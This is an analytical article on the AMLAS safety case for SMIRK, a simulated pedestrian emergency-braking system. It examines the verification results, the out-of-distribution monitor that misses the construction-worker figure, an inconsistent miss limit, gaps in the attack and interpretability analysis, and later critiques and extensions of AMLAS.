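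### How AMLAS builds the argument

The safety case follows the University of York's six-stage method, which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) set out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. Engineers start with a broad claim, such as "the network meets its safety requirements in this environment", and divide it into narrower claims until test results or other documents can support each one directly. They also record the assumptions behind each step.

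1. Scoping: engineers decide which of the whole system's safety requirements depend on the network.
2. Requirements: they translate these into measurable requirements on the network's output, which must always cover both performance and robustness.
3. Data: they specify what the data must contain and create separate sets for development, internal testing and final verification.
4. Learning: developers train the network, test it internally and record their decisions.
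5. Verification: people independent of the developers test the network on data the developers have not seen.
6. Deployment: engineers install the network in the full system, test the whole and show that it can tolerate the errors they expect.

A failure at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one. For SMIRK, the six stages produced 34 pieces of documentation and evidence.

### One requirement from top to bottom

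SMIRK's top requirement is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. In their hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), Borg and colleagues identified two ways SMIRK could violate this requirement. If it misses a pedestrian, someone may die, but the driver can still brake. If it brakes when no collision is imminent, known as ghost braking, this can also kill, and the driver has no chance to counteract it.

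The developers derived from the first hazard a requirement that the network identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios. They then turned this requirement into a numerical limit: the network may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. To meet this limit, the data had to include every type of pedestrian in the operational design domain. The simulator offered eight suitable figures. The developers trained the network on three and used two for internal tests. A separate company led the verification with the other three: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. Each figure went through the same 616 scenarios.

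The table gives the main verification results.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per 100 images within 80 m | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% (requirement) or 3% (test report) | 0.13% | 2.3% |

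With the monitor, SMIRK missed a pedestrian in 2,927 of 92,592 images taken within 50 metres, so it met the 7% limit. The team then tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, and SMIRK signalled the brakes in all of them.

In the last row, the written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences, but the test results use a limit of 3%. The complete system meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit. Borg and colleagues conclude that it meets all the requirements and do not explain the change.

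The limits also have a weak basis. The 93% comes from an illustrative example in the AMLAS guidance, and the 7% was inspired by earlier research, so neither was derived from an acceptable number of accidents. A fairly lenient limit on misses is still defensible for an emergency brake, because if it fails to react, the driver is mostly no worse off than without it, whereas ghost braking creates a new danger. Missing 7% of pedestrians would be harder to defend in a driverless car, which has no driver to brake instead.

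### The construction worker

Without the monitor, SMIRK would have exceeded its limit on false positives. The monitor reduced them from 330 to 23 within 80 metres and rejected every cube and pyramid in the test. The remaining 23 were detections of pedestrians with badly placed bounding boxes, and braking would still have been correct for any pedestrian on a collision course.

But the monitor also rejected real pedestrians, and misses within 50 metres rose from 165 to 2,927. Of the 2,762 additional misses, 2,546 (92%) were images of the construction worker, the only man in the verification data.

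The three figures appear about equally often, so roughly 29,000 of the pedestrian images within 50 metres show the worker. SMIRK missed him in about 9% of these, which is above the 7% limit. SMIRK still meets the limit on average because it nearly always found the other two. Borg and colleagues checked the limits separately for children, whom they considered the most troublesome group, but not for the worker. However, they also require the network to identify pedestrians whatever their appearance.

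On its own, the detector missed the male figure in work clothes in only 54 images across all distances. The monitor, however, discarded correct detections of him, probably because his clothes looked unlike the casual and business outfits in the training data. The problem barely showed in the internal tests, where the monitor added only 21 misses, on two figures in casual and business-casual clothes. AMLAS deserves some credit for requiring the separate verification data that revealed it.

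In a sense the monitor worked as specified. It was required to reject false detections that do not resemble the training data, but a real pedestrian may not resemble that data either. Training the autoencoder on more kinds of clothing would help with this worker, but not with clothing still missing from the training data. SMIRK could instead respond to an unfamiliar object with a warning and gentle braking, which would make both false alarms and missed pedestrians less harmful. Uber's test car in Tempe also withheld braking to avoid false alarms.

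SMIRK does not recheck an object after the monitor rejects it. If the monitor wrongly rejects the worker in the first image after the radar alert, SMIRK will not brake for him at all, even if he appears clearly a tenth of a second later. This did not happen in the system tests, but only four scenarios included him, and each ran twice, the second time with small random changes. Even if all eight runs count as independent, the failure rate could be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence.

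The safety case also includes no test of whether the detector's confidence scores are calibrated. The team chose the confidence threshold of 0.448 only because it kept false positives low on the development data. The monitor examines only the box around a detected object. An early version examined the whole image and showed promise in recognising nightfall and heavy fog, but the team dropped it because it could not distinguish the basic shapes from pedestrians. AMLAS requires a system to check during operation that its key assumptions still hold, and gives falling light levels as an example, but SMIRK's published design describes no such check.

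### Learned features and deliberate attacks

Borg and colleagues gave interpretability medium priority. They measured performance by how well two boxes overlap, partly because this measure is simple enough for an assessor to follow the argument. But SMIRK's networks do not explain their outputs, and the safety case offers no evidence, such as heatmaps or concept analysis, about which features they learned. Hawkins and colleagues allow this because AMLAS requires evidence of interpretability only where interpretability has a clear link to safety.

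In SMIRK's simulated scenes, pedestrians are almost the only objects that appear on the road, so a detector could do well by reporting anything that stands out from the background. SMIRK's developers had to add images of cylinders to the training data before the detector could distinguish pedestrians from basic shapes, and it still mistook some cones and pyramids for people. The tests include too few other objects to show whether the detector learned to recognise bodies or merely upright objects. An interpretability method might have shown which it had learned.

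The safety case does not cover deliberate attacks. Borg and colleagues state that they give security low priority because ISO 21448 excludes it. But AMLAS, the method they follow, requires engineers to consider faulty inputs at deployment, including those caused by adversarial behaviour. SMIRK's log of expected errors covers partly hidden pedestrians, distant children and the monitor's weakness at close range but has no entry for attacks, so the case is incomplete under AMLAS.

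SMIRK's design would make it easier for an attacker to prevent braking for a real person than to cause ghost braking. Ghost braking requires an object that the radar registers as on a collision course, that the detector classifies as a pedestrian, and that the monitor and the rules accept. To prevent braking, the attacker only has to make the detector miss the person or make the monitor reject the person once. Borg and colleagues planned to use SMIRK for later studies of adversarial attacks.

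### From the simulator to public roads

AMLAS requires engineers who test in a simulator to show that it represents the real operating environment. SMIRK meets this requirement automatically because the simulator is its operating environment, but for a real car this would be one of the hardest parts of the safety argument. The simulated background hardly changes apart from moving clouds, so the detector never had to ignore a deer, a signpost or a shadow. Every pedestrian has the same radar signature, and all the basic shapes share another. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that more realistic signatures could have changed the results.

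The verification data also looks broader than it is, because its more than 200,000 images show only three people. Another million images of the same people would reveal almost nothing about how SMIRK responds to anyone else. In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd examine how this kind of uncertainty limits confidence in a safety argument.

The system tests have a similar gap. The team reduced 2,430 combinations of conditions to 25 scenarios, which were supposed to include every pair of conditions at least once. That would take at least 30 scenarios, because six types of pedestrian and five walking directions make 30 pairs and each scenario covers only one of them. In the only scenario with a pedestrian moving straight towards the car, the car was travelling at 16 metres per second when she was 20 metres away, and it hit her at 15.99 metres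 per second.

SMIRK passed this test even though the car hardly slowed down, because the system only had to start braking. By a rough calculation, immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed to about 6 m/s. The published timing does not explain the difference, because the recorded delay between the radar alert and the brake signal was zero.

Success under such easy conditions is weak evidence of safety on public roads, but failure is more informative. A monitor that rejects people in unfamiliar work clothes in perfect light would probably also reject some people in rain or at dusk. The case also indicates the minimum effort to expect, since one detector in an almost empty simulated world required a two-year project and a long safety case. Borg and colleagues expect the requirements to carry over to real vehicles and the work on data and deployment to change the most.

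### Criticism of AMLAS

In *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), from the University of Warwick and the self-driving company Wayve, object that the evidence AMLAS requires is complex and expensive to produce. SMIRK supports their point about expense. But the expensive part, independent verification with new figures, also exposed the monitor's weakness, so the saving would not justify dropping it.

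They also argue that AMLAS concentrates on development and does not fully address networks that keep learning on the road. This is true, though AMLAS is mainly intended for networks that learn before deployment. It requires monitoring in operation, and engineers have to repeat the deployment stage for every update. A manufacturer that updates its network every few weeks would still find this burdensome, particularly because most of the work is manual, as Chen and colleagues point out.

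AMLAS covers only the learned component and assumes that the requirements it receives are correct. For SMIRK, that includes assuming that the driver can easily brake for a pedestrian the system misses, which may not be true of a driver who has come to rely on it. York has since added SACE, higher-level guidance in eight stages that covers the whole system in its environment, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems*.

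A more basic objection is that the detector is opaque. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that when a system needs very high confidence, engineers must thoroughly understand its internal design as well as test it. The evidence for SMIRK's detector consists almost entirely of tests. Borg and colleagues reply in effect that mathematical verification is not yet mature enough for a network as complex as YOLOv5. Both positions are reasonable, but together they mean that a safety case based on tests can support a claim that the miss rate is below 7%, but hardly a claim that it is below one in a million.

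### Counterarguments, new models and automation

Chen and colleagues build on Assurance 2.0, a framework by Bloomfield and Rushby in which engineers also write down "defeaters", or reasons why a claim might be false. The engineers must then refute each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk. A good defeater for SMIRK would have been "The monitor may reject people whose clothes were not in the training data". Checking it would have required separate results for each pedestrian figure.

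To find such gaps, Chen and colleagues divide a car's life into requirements, testing and operation, and check each phase for problems with people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. They apply this method to an end-to-end driving model, which has no list of detected pedestrians, so engineers cannot set a limit like SMIRK's 7% for it. They aim to identify a complete set of safety arguments, which seems too ambitious because prompting engineers to look for a problem doesn't guarantee that they will find it.

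Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025), one of whom co-wrote AMLAS, propose a change to its requirements in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*. They argue that engineers should state the exact conditions under which each performance limit must hold, rather than separate performance from robustness. If SMIRK's requirements had done this for clothing, its average would not have hidden the worker.

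Their own proposal covers camera problems, such as scratches, misalignment and low light. They sort 22 of these into five groups and list the combinations within each group, which gives 252 sets of conditions. Combining all five groups would give about 81 million. The shorter list is manageable, but it omits combinations such as a scratched lens in low light, because scratches and light belong to different groups. The list also includes malicious attacks as a condition that is either present or absent, which at least puts attacks into the safety requirements, though without a threat model.

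Other researchers are extending these arguments to new kinds of model. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS to networks that learn by trial and error, with the example of a vehicle that must reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and unsafe areas. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026), which cites SMIRK, develops reusable arguments for models that combine vision, language and driving actions.

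Language models may reduce the manual work. *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (2024) tests whether they can fill in a standard argument for a particular system, and *SmartGSN* (2024) uses them to recognise standard patterns in existing safety cases. *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) describes practical experience with generating defeaters, which are objections to a safety argument. Generating defeaters seems the most promising use, because people can easily discard a bad objection, whereas a fluent but unsupported argument could mislead an assessor. Some checks need only a short script, which could compare each limit in the requirements with the one in the test report and would have caught SMIRK's change from 1% to 3%.
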